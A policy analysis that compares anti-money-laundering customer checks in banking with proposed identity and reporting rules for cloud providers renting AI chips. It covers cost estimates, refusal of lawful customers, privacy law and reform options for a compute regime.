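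The Coalition's figure for banks is a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who rents a web server, though a better one for a company that wants 10,000 AI chips. It comes from a survey by Fenergo, which sells customer-checking software to banks. Nearly all the banks surveyed had between 500 and 3,000 employees on customer checks, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even at the fastest combination, 500 employees and 4,000 reviews, each employee would finish eight a month, or one for every 20 hours of work. Opening a student's current account doesn't take that long, so these must largely be reviews of companies with complicated ownership.

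Commerce's weakest assumption was a thousand accounts a year, which is far too few for a large cloud company, particularly if it has to check Americans to find out who is foreign. The Coalition overshot by citing nearly 200 million live websites and billions of users of virtual private networks. Those are worldwide totals of existing sites and users, but the relevant number is how many new customers sign up with American providers each year.

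The Coalition has the better argument on set-up costs. Commerce allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, worth $9,440, to develop a programme. That might pay for a written policy, but the provider would also have to change its sign-up system and store identity documents securely. One large bank spent $3.7 million on ownership checks, so a seven-figure cost is realistic for a big firm, but $1 million looks high for a small one. One of the community banks GAO studied paid $10,000 a year for all its AML software. A small cloud firm could also buy a ready-made service, though it would still have to connect it to its own systems.

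### Two designs compared

The cost of a compute rule depends far more on how many customers it covers than on the price of each check. Suppose a rule requires 500 providers to check everyone who opens a cloud account, and 10 million people and companies open one each year. Suppose also that the check costs $15 for 95 percent of these customers, as at the banks GAO studied, and $118 for the remaining 5 percent, all companies. The checks wrongly flag 1 percent of customers in this example, and each flag takes two hours to clear.

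A second rule covers only the 200 largest customers of 20 providers. Each customer gets a much more thorough yearly review, which takes 80 hours of a manager's time and 20 hours of a lawyer's. A member of staff then spends a quarter of the working year monitoring what that customer does. The cost estimates for both rules use Commerce's wage figures and its highest figures for yearly updates and certification. They also use the Coalition's figure of $1 million for setting up a programme, spread over ten years without interest.

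| Yearly cost | Every new account | 200 largest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | $202 million | $2.5 million |
| Clearing flags or monitoring | $24 million | $11.8 million |
| Set-up | $50 million | $2 million |
| Updates and certification | $22 million | $0.9 million |
| Total | about $297 million | about $17 million |
| Cost per customer checked | $30 | $86,000 |

The numbers of customers and providers are invented, but the comparison holds under very different assumptions. If software cut the price of a simple check from $15 to $1, the first design would still cost about $164 million. If there were 600 large customers instead of 200, the second would cost about $46 million. Applying the Coalition's range of $500 to $4,500 to all 10 million accounts would bring the total to between $5 billion and $45 billion. The upper end exceeds what LexisNexis estimated for the entire American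 financial industry in 2022, which also suggests that those prices do not apply to ordinary accounts.

The second design costs far more per customer, but these customers can afford it. Renting 10,000 chips for 90 days at an assumed $2 per chip-hour costs $43 million, so an $86,000 check would add about 0.2 percent. A $30 check would cost more than many small cloud customers pay in a month, and the 2024 proposal would also have covered free trials. Neither total includes the cost of officials to read any reports, or the harm to customers whom providers refuse.

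### The break-even fraction

A rule pays for itself if the harm it prevents is worth at least as much as it costs:

fraction of harm the rule must prevent = yearly cost ÷ yearly harm

If hackers using rented American servers did $10 billion of damage a year, identity checks on every account, at a total cost of $297 million, would have to prevent about 3 percent of that damage to cover their cost. The $10 billion is hypothetical because nobody has a good figure. Commerce conceded that it lacked the data to value its rule's benefits, and the Coalition complained that there was no reliable data on the harm or on how much identity checks would reduce it.

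The formula is hard to fill in even for money laundering, where estimates of cost and criminal proceeds exist. Dividing LexisNexis's worldwide cost of $206.1 billion by Pol's $3 trillion in criminal proceeds gives about 7 percent, but proceeds are a poor measure of harm. A drug dealer's revenue comes from willing buyers, while the harm consists of addiction, violence and overdoses, and could be much larger or smaller than the revenue. The cost should also exclude whatever banks would spend without the rules. And the formula requires the harm that would occur without the rules, which nobody can observe because almost every country has them.

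Even if all these numbers were right, nobody could check whether the rules had cut crime by 7 percent, because estimates of criminal proceeds are too imprecise.

The yearly harm from rare AI disasters is even harder to estimate, because it is an average over events that may never have happened. It equals the chance of a disaster in a given year multiplied by the loss. The next table shows what fraction of that harm the $17 million design would have to prevent.

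| Yearly chance of a disaster | If the loss is $10 billion | If the loss is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 0.17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 170% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,700% | 17% |

Where the result is above 100 percent, the rule would not be worth its cost even if it prevented every disaster. Experience is little help in judging which row is right, because even if the chance of a disaster were 1 in 100 each year, a decade would still have a 90 percent chance of passing without one.

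The fraction of harm that customer checks could prevent is also uncertain, but easier to reason about. The checks can stop a disaster only if the person who would cause it rents computing power and the provider would turn them away. If one disaster in five would come from such a customer, and the checks caught one in four of those customers, the rule would prevent 5 percent of the harm. That would be enough in two of the six cases in the table.

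Assuming a large enough loss can make even a very wasteful rule look worthwhile, so it is safer to ask what the more expensive design adds. Checking every account costs about $280 million a year more than checking only the largest customers, and small accounts cannot supply the computing power for a very large training run. Reductions in hacking and other ordinary abuse would therefore have to justify most of the extra spending, however large the risk from advanced AI may be.

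## Costs to lawful customers: refused service and lost privacy

Compliance budgets leave out any harm AML rules do to customers. Some customers lose their accounts without being accused of anything, and those who keep their accounts lose some privacy. Both losses count against the rules in the last step of the proportionality test only if the rules caused them, which is hard to establish for closed accounts.

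### Why banks drop lawful customers

De-risking doesn't require a bank to think that any particular customer is guilty. A bank that cares only about money will drop a group when:

profit per customer before compliance < cost of checks + (chance of a fine × size of the fine)

Suppose a bank serves 50 charities that work abroad and earns $3,000 a year from each. A specialist in such charities costs $100,000 a year, or $2,000 per charity, and reviewing each charity costs another $800. The bank also estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance per charity each year of missing something and paying a $50 million fine, which adds an expected $500. The total is $3,300, so the bank loses $300 on each charity and closes all 50 accounts. If it had 100 such charities, the specialist would cost only $1,000 per charity and the bank would make $700 on each. A small group of similar customers is therefore more likely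 to lose its accounts than a large one, however honest its members are.

Closing the accounts saves this bank $15,000 a year. A charity that can no longer pay its staff in Sudan may lose far more, but the bank doesn't bear that loss. The charities could offer to pay an extra $300 each, but a bank that has no idea how likely a fine is cannot work out what to charge.

Official reviews tend to attribute de-risking mainly to profitability. The U.S. Treasury's de-risking strategy (2023) named it as the primary factor in banks' decisions. FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) reached the same view and suggested that AML rules "are not the main cause". But both bodies acknowledge that the cost of AML checks reduces profit, so the rules may be more responsible than these findings suggest. The charities in the example are unprofitable only because of the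 rules. Measuring the rules' contribution would require knowing how many of the dropped customers were profitable before compliance costs. FATF conceded that the extent of this contribution was unclear.

FATF also found a fault in its own standards, which require extra checks on high-risk customers but make simpler checks on low-risk customers optional and attach warnings to them. A cautious bank or government therefore has little reason to use the simpler checks. FATF's assessors had also not consistently examined whether a country's measures disrupted lawful charities, and some governments had deliberately restricted charities in the name of "FATF compliance".

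### How many customers lose service

According to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, the Treasury's strategy singled out small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through American banks.

For charities, the most useful survey is still *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), by Sue Eckert, Kay Guinane and Andrea Hall, which questioned a random sample of about 300 American charities working abroad. Two thirds had some trouble with banks. Delayed transfers affected 37 percent, but only 10 percent had been unable to open an account and 6 percent had lost one. A late 2025 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group, found much higher rates among the 20 charities that answered. Fifteen had had transfers delayed or rejected since 2016, and seven had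 had accounts closed or frozen. Charities with banking problems were probably more likely to answer, so the higher rates don't show that access has worsened. The answers about the reasons for these problems are more informative. Nine of the 20 charities said they had received no explanation, and only one had heard profitability mentioned.

Evidence on money-transfer firms is thinner. GAO interviewed 12 that served fragile countries such as Somalia and found that nine had resorted to channels outside the banking system, such as cash couriers, after banks closed or restricted their accounts. These channels are harder for the authorities to monitor. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF makes the same complaint about charities in its *Submission for Phase II of the Unintended Consequences (UIC) Workstream*, and argues that de-risking undermines FATF's own goals. If so, de-risking is also a reason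 to doubt that the rules work, because the money still moves but investigators learn less about it.

GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) estimated that 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, with a margin of error of 11 points. That figure doesn't show how many accounts were closed, and some of the customers may well have been launderers. Better evidence of de-risking is the report's estimate that 80 percent of these banks had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because such customers attracted closer attention from regulators.

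The best data concern correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments for them. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that the number of active correspondents fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. WOCCU's *Correspondent Banking Relationships Continue to Decline* reports that the fall had reached about 25 percent by 2020. Countries that FATF had repeatedly named as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more than others. Rice and von Peter regard part of the retreat as intended, since the rules are supposed to make banks wary of such places. Countries rarely lost access completely, and most could still receive payments through longer chains of banks.

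Banks that end relationships give different reasons from banks that lose them. In a 2017 survey cited by Rice and von Peter, about 40 percent of banks attributed closures to a change of business strategy and 22 percent to compliance and reputation. About a third had left relationships that were no longer profitable, in some cases because of the checks they required. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of 91 banks that had lost relationships. Of these banks, 37 percent said the business no longer justified the cost of the checks, 32 percent blamed stricter enforcement of AML rules, and only 3 percent mentioned weaker demand from their own customers. They were explaining another bank's decision, but had no obvious reason to favor a particular explanation.

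Borchert and colleagues also compared exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey in towns where at least one bank branch had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in towns where none had. Two years after the loss, exports in the affected towns were 53 percent lower than in the others. After four years, the affected firms employed 11.8 percent fewer people. They sold more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost exports. *Broken Relationships*, a revised version of the paper by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, adds that some firms closed.

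The exact size of these losses is uncertain. The data on lost correspondents came from only 23 banks, and one of the two main statistical methods showed small differences between the towns even before the banks lost correspondents. A simpler estimate, which allows for effects on other firms in the same industry, put the fall in exports at 37 percent. An $8.9 billion American fine on BNP Paribas in 2014 set off the retreat. The fine was for breaking sanctions rather than AML rules, though banks took it as a warning about both. Still, every version of the analysis found substantial harm to exporters whom nobody had accused of laundering money.

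### The American dispute over closed accounts

American politicians have taken up account closures since 2025, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with AML rules. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), an executive order in August 2025 told bank regulators to stop considering "reputational risk", the danger that a customer might embarrass the bank. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, and the FDIC then issued a rule that forbids both agencies to penalise a bank on this ground. The rule also bars them from pressing a bank to close accounts because of a customer's views, or solely because a lawful business is politically unpopular. It took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026).

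In October the OCC accused the largest national banks of having "denied, debanked and discriminated against" customers and lawful businesses (Norman-Diamond and Mizell, 2026, *US regulator accuses nation's largest banks of debanking customers over political views*). Law360's *OCC Says Big Banks Cut Off Customers Over Reputation Risk* describes the finding in milder terms, as numerous cases in which reputation policies disadvantaged customers because of their ideology. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then took action against the nine banks in the OCC's report (Compliance Week, 2026, *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report*).

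These cases are poor evidence of the harm AML rules do to lawful customers. In a statement on the new rule, the head of the OCC said that regulators and banks had used reputation as a pretext for decisions that had nothing to do with "even BSA/AML compliance". Likewise, whether FATF counts the loss of an account as de-risking depends on the reason for it. The new rule also leaves banks with the same financial incentives to drop customers. A bank can still drop a charity that costs too much to check, and can still expect a fine if it keeps one it should have dropped.

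Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reported that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts within a few months. Experts believed that banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies. If the experts are right, a change of government can alter which customers a bank considers risky, even if those customers do nothing different.

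Customers who lose an account often cannot find out why. Regulators allow a bank to explain a closure as long as it does not reveal a suspicion report. In *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, Pratt (2026) argues that explanations should be compulsory. This would help charities whose accounts are closed because of cost. But if a bank explained every closure except those where it had filed a report, its silence would reveal the report.

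### What the US Supreme Court allowed

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), bankers, bank customers and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the Bank Secrecy Act violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that a bank does not seize anything by keeping a copy of a cheque, since the government still needs legal process to see it. He also wrote that the cash reports did not violate the banks' rights, because the banks were parties to the transactions and businesses have a weaker claim to secrecy than people do.

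The Court did not decide whether those reports violated the customers' rights, because none of the customers had said that they made cash transactions above $10,000, and so they lacked standing. Two justices in the majority, Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, warned that a significant extension of the reporting duties would raise difficult constitutional questions. Since then, the threshold has stayed at $10,000 despite inflation, so the cash reports now cover much smaller sums in real terms, and Congress has also required reports of suspicious transactions.

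Justice William O. Douglas dissented because cheques reveal a customer's doctors, lawyers, political allies and religion, writing that "in a sense a person is defined by the checks he writes." Justice Thurgood Marshall thought the seizure took place when the government forced the bank to make the copy. Later legal process offered little protection, because the customer might never hear of it. Justice William Brennan objected that Congress had given the Treasury too much discretion over what to demand.

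Two years later, *United States v. Miller* (1976) removed most of the remaining protection. Federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey distillery used subpoenas to obtain Mitch Miller's records from two banks, which did not tell him. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective. The Court ruled 7–2 that any defects didn't matter, because the records belonged to the banks and Miller had voluntarily shared the information, taking the risk that they would pass it on. Brennan replied in dissent that customers had little choice about sharing the information, since nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account. Marshall again argued that the duty to keep the records was itself unconstitutional.

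Congress responded in 1978 with a law that often gives customers notice and a chance to object when federal agencies seek their bank records, but the law exempted reports required by the BSA. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend *Miller* to mobile phone location history but left it in place for bank records.

These rulings provide little evidence on proportionality. The Court in *Miller* found that the customer had no protected interest, so it had nothing to weigh against the government's need.

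### Why the EU court closed public ownership registers

In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice weighed privacy against the fight against money laundering. A 2018 directive had opened national registers of beneficial owners to any member of the public. Before that, outsiders had to show a legitimate interest. WM, who owned a property company in Luxembourg, feared that publication would expose him and his family to kidnapping and blackmail. Sovim, a company, also wanted to keep its owner's details private.

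The court considered public access to the register a serious interference with owners' private life and personal data, even though the information concerned business. The register gave each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake in the company. Anyone could use these details to build a picture of the owner's wealth and investments, then copy the information and pass it on, and the owner could do little about misuse.

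The court then applied the proportionality test. It held that preventing money laundering was a legitimate aim, important enough to justify even a serious interference, and that public access was suitable because greater transparency could contribute to that aim. It did not require measured results, a standard that would have been much harder to meet.

The court found that public access was not necessary. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the court replied that this did not justify giving everyone access. It considered that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering had a legitimate interest, as did people about to do business with a company. It also held that fighting laundering was primarily a job for the authorities and banks, which had access anyway, and that any benefit from public access did not make up for the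 greater intrusion. Governments could grant exemptions in exceptional cases, but the court did not consider this enough of a safeguard.

Luxembourg and the Netherlands shut off public access to their ownership registers within days of the ruling, and a 2024 directive restored the legitimate-interest test. Governments can still make firms identify their customers' owners and let investigators see the results. For compute, the ruling would be a strong argument against a public list of who owns the largest customers, and a much weaker one against a confidential file.

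Confidential files can leak, however. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior FinCEN official, gave a BuzzFeed News journalist more than 2,000 suspicion reports, which became the basis for the "FinCEN Files" investigation in 2020. The articles revealed serious failings at large banks, and Edwards, who went to prison for six months, maintained that she was a whistleblower. But the reports also named people who had never been convicted of a crime. Because banks may not tell customers about a report, many of those people could not have known that one existed.

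### Reports on cloud customers and the Stored Communications Act

Records held by computer companies have a protection that bank records lack. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly because *Miller* had left it doubtful whether the Constitution protected such records. With a few exceptions, the Act bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process.

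The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, argued that the 2024 draft cloud rule would have forced providers to break this law. CDT (2024) pointed out that the draft defined cloud providers much as the Act defines the companies it covers. The reports on foreign AI training would have included names, addresses and means of payment, all of which the Act protects. The government needs at least a subpoena to obtain them, and perhaps a court order for some internet address records. The exception for consent did not fit, and neither did the one for emergencies, which requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Commerce relied on a general law on economic emergencies, which in CDT's view could not override a specific statute.

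This argument is strong, though no court has tested it because the rule never became final. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) made the same objection and noted that Commerce had not explained how to reconcile the two laws. A constitutional challenge would be harder to win. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) claimed that reports without a judge's order or any suspicion of crime violate the Fourth Amendment, but *Shultz* and *Miller* both support the opposite conclusion.

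The conflict with the Act concerns only the reports. CDT accepted that the draft's duty to keep records was compatible with the Act, and listed ways for the government to obtain those records, such as a subpoena in a criminal investigation. If CDT is right, Commerce can require providers to keep records and can ask for them in a particular case, but only Congress can authorise routine reporting of customer records to the government.

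### Keeping identity records for two years

CDT nevertheless considered the record-keeping duty disproportionate. Providers would have had to keep a foreign customer's identity and payment details, and a log of the internet address and time of each connection, until two years after the account closed or was last used. Banks keep identity records for longer, so CDT's stronger objection is that the duty would have covered every foreign customer, whether or not there was reason to suspect them. CDT asked Commerce to require providers to keep less information for a shorter time.

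EU case law gives this argument partial support. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everybody's communications for six months to two years, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime. But in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court allowed governments to require companies to keep everyone's basic identity details and, for a limited time, the IP addresses they connect from. By that standard, keeping a customer's name and address would be easier to justify than keeping two years of connection logs.

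Commerce could defend keeping records on the grounds that victims often discover an attack months later, when a provider without records could not identify who had rented the server. That is a reason to keep some records for as long as attacks usually take to come to light, but not to start the period only when the account closes. If a customer rented a server for ten years, the provider would have to keep the first day's log for twelve years.

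Americans would also have lost privacy, although the rule was not aimed at them. They might have had to show a passport to prove that they were exempt, since foreigners can also get an American driving licence. CDT expected many providers to keep copies in case of an audit, and wanted the rule to require them to destroy the documents promptly after checking them. A leak could have harmed journalists and dissidents the most.

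The Global Network Initiative, whose members include human-rights groups as well as Microsoft and Google, objected to any requirement that customers provide personal data to receive service. It warned that governments would demand the data and that hackers would try to steal it. An activist abroad who hosts a website on an American server may have good reason to fear both. The Initiative also noted that the senior managers responsible for compliance might be personally liable for mistakes, which would encourage them to collect too much data and refuse too many customers.

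### Why chip-hours reveal less than bank records

A scheme limited to the largest AI customers would avoid most of these problems. It would also create only a few hundred files to protect instead of millions. A record that a company rented 10,000 chips for 90 days reveals nothing about anyone's doctor, religion or political allies. The privacy case against reporting total chip-hours is therefore weak, although a company might reasonably fear that competitors would learn from a leak when it was training its next model.

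The reply works less well for the identity checks in such schemes. Egan and Heim's scheme, for example, would collect the home addresses and identification numbers of a customer's key staff and owners. These are personal data even if the customer is a large company, as *WM and Sovim* makes clear. The reply also does not answer the objection based on the Stored Communications Act, which protects the records of business customers too. A report containing only a company's name and chip-hours would still be a customer record.

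### Who might be refused compute

A provider can weigh the profit from a customer against the cost of checking it, as a bank does. Under the 2024 draft, small foreign customers would have been most at risk of losing service. If a start-up in Nairobi brought a provider $100 of profit a year and checking it cost $118, the provider would lose money in the first year. It might stop accepting small foreign companies, or at least end their free trials. A rule that covers only the largest customers removes this risk, because even a thorough check costs little relative to what they pay.

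A scheme that looks for suspicious ties could cause trouble for academics. A university group may draw on several grants, employ visiting researchers from China and have a director who also holds a post there. Egan and Heim listed unclear funding and links to foreign research institutions among the possible signs of high risk. Few university groups would reach Egan and Heim's threshold, but those that did would take a long time to check and might bring in less money than a company of similar size.

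For large foreign customers, the penalty is a stronger reason to refuse service than the cost of the check. Suppose a data-centre operator rents 1,000 chips to a Singapore company at $2 an hour each and keeps a fifth of the $17.5 million it charges over a year, or $3.5 million. If a breach of the November 2026 rule would cost the operator $50 million, it should refuse the customer if it sees more than about a 7 percent chance that the company's real parent is in China. When chips are scarce, it will refuse at a much lower probability, because it can rent the same chips to someone else and lose almost nothing, whereas a bank that drops a charity loses the charity's business.

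A refused customer may also have few alternatives. Borchert and colleagues found that firms could not easily replace a lost correspondent bank, partly because so few banks do this work. Large AI clusters also have few suppliers, and if they all read the same rule cautiously, they might all refuse a lawful company with a Chinese minority shareholder. Unlike bank reporting rules, the November rule creates no secret reports, so an operator can tell such a company the problem and let it prove who owns it.

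There is no evidence yet that any of this has happened. In early December 2026 the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and nobody had published figures on refusals. More refusals are likely around mid-February 2027, when the grace period for existing arrangements ends. Many of those will be refusals the rule is meant to produce. Only refusals of customers who need no licence should count as de-risking, and neither BIS nor the providers are required to record them.

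## Repairs tried in banking and their equivalents for compute

Regulators have known about most of these faults for years and have tried several repairs. Nearly all leave the basic duties in place and change how banks carry them out or how officials use the results. There is little evidence on whether the repairs help, so the case for copying one in a compute rule depends mostly on how well it matches the fault it is meant to fix.

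### Matching checks to risk

Under the risk-based approach, a bank works out which customers and services are most likely to be involved in crime, checks those thoroughly and checks the rest less. This keeps it from spending as much time on a pensioner's savings account as on a shell company.

Banks have been more willing to add checks for risky customers than to drop them for safe ones, because skipping a check saves little and may lead to a fine. In February 2025 FATF tried to change this by rewording its first recommendation to call for measures "proportionate" to risk instead of "commensurate" with it. FATF also told countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower, and told supervisors to guard against overcompliance.

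FATF uses "proportionate" more narrowly than courts do. It wants stronger checks where the risk is higher, but nobody has to show that the checks work or that milder ones would be inadequate. There is no evidence yet that the new wording has changed what banks do. The shell-company experiments give some reason for doubt, since banks barely distinguished suspicious customers from harmless ones even though FATF already expected them to.

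Egan and Heim's compute scheme is risk-based in a simple way, because it uses the amount of compute to decide whom to check. A rule could instead let each provider assess its own risks, as banks do. FinCEN defends this approach by arguing that banks know their customers and risks better than the government does. This is plausible because banks have dealt with fraud and laundering for decades. A compute provider knows how many chips a customer rents but has little experience of which AI projects turn out to be dangerous, so the government would have to define the risks for it.

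### Judging programmes by effectiveness

Examiners can easily check whether a bank has written procedures and filed its forms, which encourages banks to concentrate on paperwork. In 2025 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation".

Congress had already tried to shift attention to results with the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. Under the Act, banks should direct more resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones, and the Treasury must publish national priorities, which examiners must take into account when they assess a bank. Congress also wanted investigators to give banks more regular feedback.

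FinCEN has been slow to turn this into a rule. In September 2020, before the Act passed, it considered defining an effective programme partly by whether the bank gave the authorities highly useful information. A full proposal in 2024 drew 86 comments, few of them supportive. Some commenters expected higher costs with no gain in effectiveness, and others feared that examiners would still punish banks for doing less about low-risk customers. FinCEN withdrew that proposal and published a new one in April 2026.

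The new proposal counts a programme as effective if the bank establishes and maintains it. Establishing it means designing internal controls based on the bank's risks, arranging independent testing, training staff and appointing a responsible officer in the United States. Maintaining it means carrying out that design "in all material respects". FinCEN says "paper programs" would not be enough, and its director would consider how useful a bank's information is when deciding whether to punish it. But usefulness is not part of the definition, so a bank's programme could count as effective even if it never helped an investigator.

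The proposal would change punishment more than duties. Once a bank had properly designed its programme, regulators could take serious action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. Bank regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice of such action so that it could comment. Lower expected fines should reduce defensive reporting, according to Takáts's model. However, the protection covers only the duty to run a programme, not the separate duty to file suspicion reports, so banks would still have some reason to file when in doubt.

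FinCEN presented the proposal as a way to reduce the compliance burden, but in its own analysis it expects total spending to stay the same. It predicts that banks will move resources from low-risk to high-risk work and may achieve more for the same money. The law firm Orrick concludes in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) that the essential structure of AML programmes would not change.

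The Federal Reserve proposed matching changes in July, and all of these rules were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN plans to give firms 12 months to prepare after it issues a final rule, so banks are unlikely to have to comply before late 2027.

A compute regulator could measure results more directly by sending providers applications from invented front companies and counting how many they refuse. If a provider caught 14 out of 20, its estimated catch rate would be 70 percent, give or take about 20 points. Even this imprecise estimate would show how well the check works, which a review of written procedures cannot do. Leniency towards isolated mistakes would be harder to copy from banking. A bank with a million customers can miss one launderer without much harm, but if a compute provider has ten large customers,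 the one it misses may be the only one the check needed to catch.

### Changes to suspicion reports

In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports, hoping to spare banks work that doesn't help investigators. The agencies confirmed, for example, that a bank need not file a report just because a cash transaction is close to $10,000, and need not record why it decided not to file. The underlying law did not change, so the answers help only if examiners follow them.

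In September 2026 the regulators also confirmed that banks may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, as long as they do not reveal that a suspicion report exists. The answer may clear up a suspicion before the bank files a report. Compute providers have even more reason to ask, because they usually cannot see what a customer is running. A compute rule could also drop secrecy for routine reports on large training runs, since a customer who knows about a report can correct mistakes in it.

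The lawyer Biben (2025), in *Potential Paths To Modernizing The Bank Secrecy Act*, proposes a short digital suspicion report, with details added only if law enforcement asks. This would save banks little. In GAO's study, completing and filing the form accounted for about 7 percent of the cost of suspicion reporting, so halving that work would cut the total cost by 3 or 4 percent. A short form would suit compute better because the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates are already in the provider's billing records.

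### Feedback from investigators

Banks rarely learn which of their reports investigators use. Suppose one of a bank's monitoring rules produces 900 reports a year, of which investigators use two, while another produces 100, of which they use 20. Without feedback, the bank cannot tell which rule is more useful. With it, the bank could drop the first rule, cut its reports by 90 percent and still supply 20 of the 22 useful ones.

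Judge and Kashyap consider feedback essential to a system in which private firms collect information for the state. They note that GAO and others have called for more feedback, and that it has improved but still needs much improvement. They also cite research suggesting that compliance staff identify with law enforcement, who use their reports, but deal mainly with supervisors, who often do not understand the work well.

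The evidence for feedback is mostly such arguments rather than before-and-after measurements. Feedback can also mislead. If some reports become useful only after several years, a bank that judges its monitoring rules on one year of results may drop a good rule.

With only tens of compute reports a year, an official could discuss each one with the provider that sent it and explain, for instance, that a customer's use of chips was ordinary but its source of funding deserved a closer look. But providers would have few examples to learn from, and a regulator that never identified a dangerous customer would have no successes to describe.

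### Requests about named suspects

Police can also give banks the names of suspects and ask for information, instead of waiting for reports. American law enforcement can send such requests through FinCEN, and banks are allowed to share information with one another about possible laundering. These channels may reveal accounts that no single bank would have found suspicious and that separate reports would therefore miss. FinCEN also runs the FinCEN Exchange, a voluntary programme in which officials and firms discuss priority threats.

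Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, which began in 2015, brings together police officers and vetted staff from large banks to work on live cases. The police describe a suspected network, and the banks search their records for accounts and associates. By the early 2020s, the National Crime Agency had credited the taskforce with supporting more than 950 investigations and contributing to over 280 arrests and the seizure or restraint of about £86 million.

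Those counts are encouraging, but they do not show how the same investigations would have gone without the taskforce. The police presumably also bring it their more important cases. Britain has not tested whether targeted requests could replace mass reporting, because mass reporting continues alongside the taskforce.

Export-control agents investigating a suspected front company could send its name, its address and the names of its directors to every large compute provider. If one provider recognised the company and another recognised a director, the agents might find a customer who had divided its work between the two providers. But voluntary meetings like Britain's could conflict with the Stored Communications Act, so the agents would need a subpoena or other legal process unless Congress created an exception.

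### Whether reforms only add duties

Critics complain that reforms add duties without removing any. Judge and Kashyap describe the American history as "a largely one-way ratchet", with some attempts at rebalancing. Biben argues that earlier reforms kept a system built on the volume of reports. Even the 2020 Act, which was supposed to focus banks' efforts, gave millions of companies a new duty by creating the ownership register. The 2026 programme proposal is open to the same complaint because, according to Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026), many of its core elements restate existing requirements and expectations.

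The criticism was largely fair until 2025, but the government has since removed or eased several duties. The clearest case is the ownership register, from which 99.9 percent of companies are now exempt (Randall, 2026, *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*). Banks no longer have to recheck a company's owners each time it opens an account. FinCEN has also narrowed its special cash-reporting order near the Mexican border from whole counties to particular postcodes, and delayed AML duties for investment advisers until 2028. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the agency abandoned a six-year-old proposal on cross-border payments, though this is weaker evidence because the duty never took effect.

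Some of the cuts come with new requirements. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), the November 2026 proposal to make the relief on repeat checks permanent would also specify information that banks must obtain about each owner. An alert on the proposal by the law firm WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), links the changes to immigration status, which has little obvious connection with laundering. The two main reporting duties, for large cash transactions and suspicious activity, remain in place.

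Removing duties can also leave gaps. FATF (2026) has published a new evaluation of the United States, based on a visit in March 2026. Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026) reports that it rates transparency about company ownership "low" and places the country under enhanced follow-up. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) adds that weak regulation of professionals outside finance is another vulnerability. But the low rating is poor evidence that ending the ownership register did harm, because FATF also gave the country its lowest grade for ownership transparency in 2016, before the register existed.

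A compute rule could keep reporting duties from accumulating if each duty expired after, say, three years unless the regulator showed that it had used the reports. An expiry date would also suit a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

### Eight principles for redesigning the system

Judge and Kashyap propose eight principles for reform, along with periodic "blue-sky" reviews of the whole system, preferably including people who are not immersed in it. They derived the principles from the system's history and from economic reasoning, and nobody has tested them as a package. All eight apply to compute in some way.

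| Principle | Possible meaning for compute |
|---|---|
| 1. Before patching the system for a new threat, consider whether restructuring it would work better in the medium term | Don't extend a rule about hackers to advanced AI without asking whether it suits both |
| 2. Count any loss of future flexibility as a cost | Let the regulator change thresholds easily, and set expiry dates |
| 3. Give priority to the biggest loophole | Compare rented chips with smuggled chips and resold access |
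| 4. Expect evasion to cross borders | Coordinate with countries that host large data centres |
| 5. Spend so that an extra dollar achieves about as much in one area as in another | Weigh providers' checks against hiring more investigators |
| 6. Be realistic about resources, capacity, incentives and information | Require no report that officials lack the staff or expertise to read |
| 7. Start from the protections that already apply in similar settings, and justify any departure | Treat the Stored Communications Act as the baseline |
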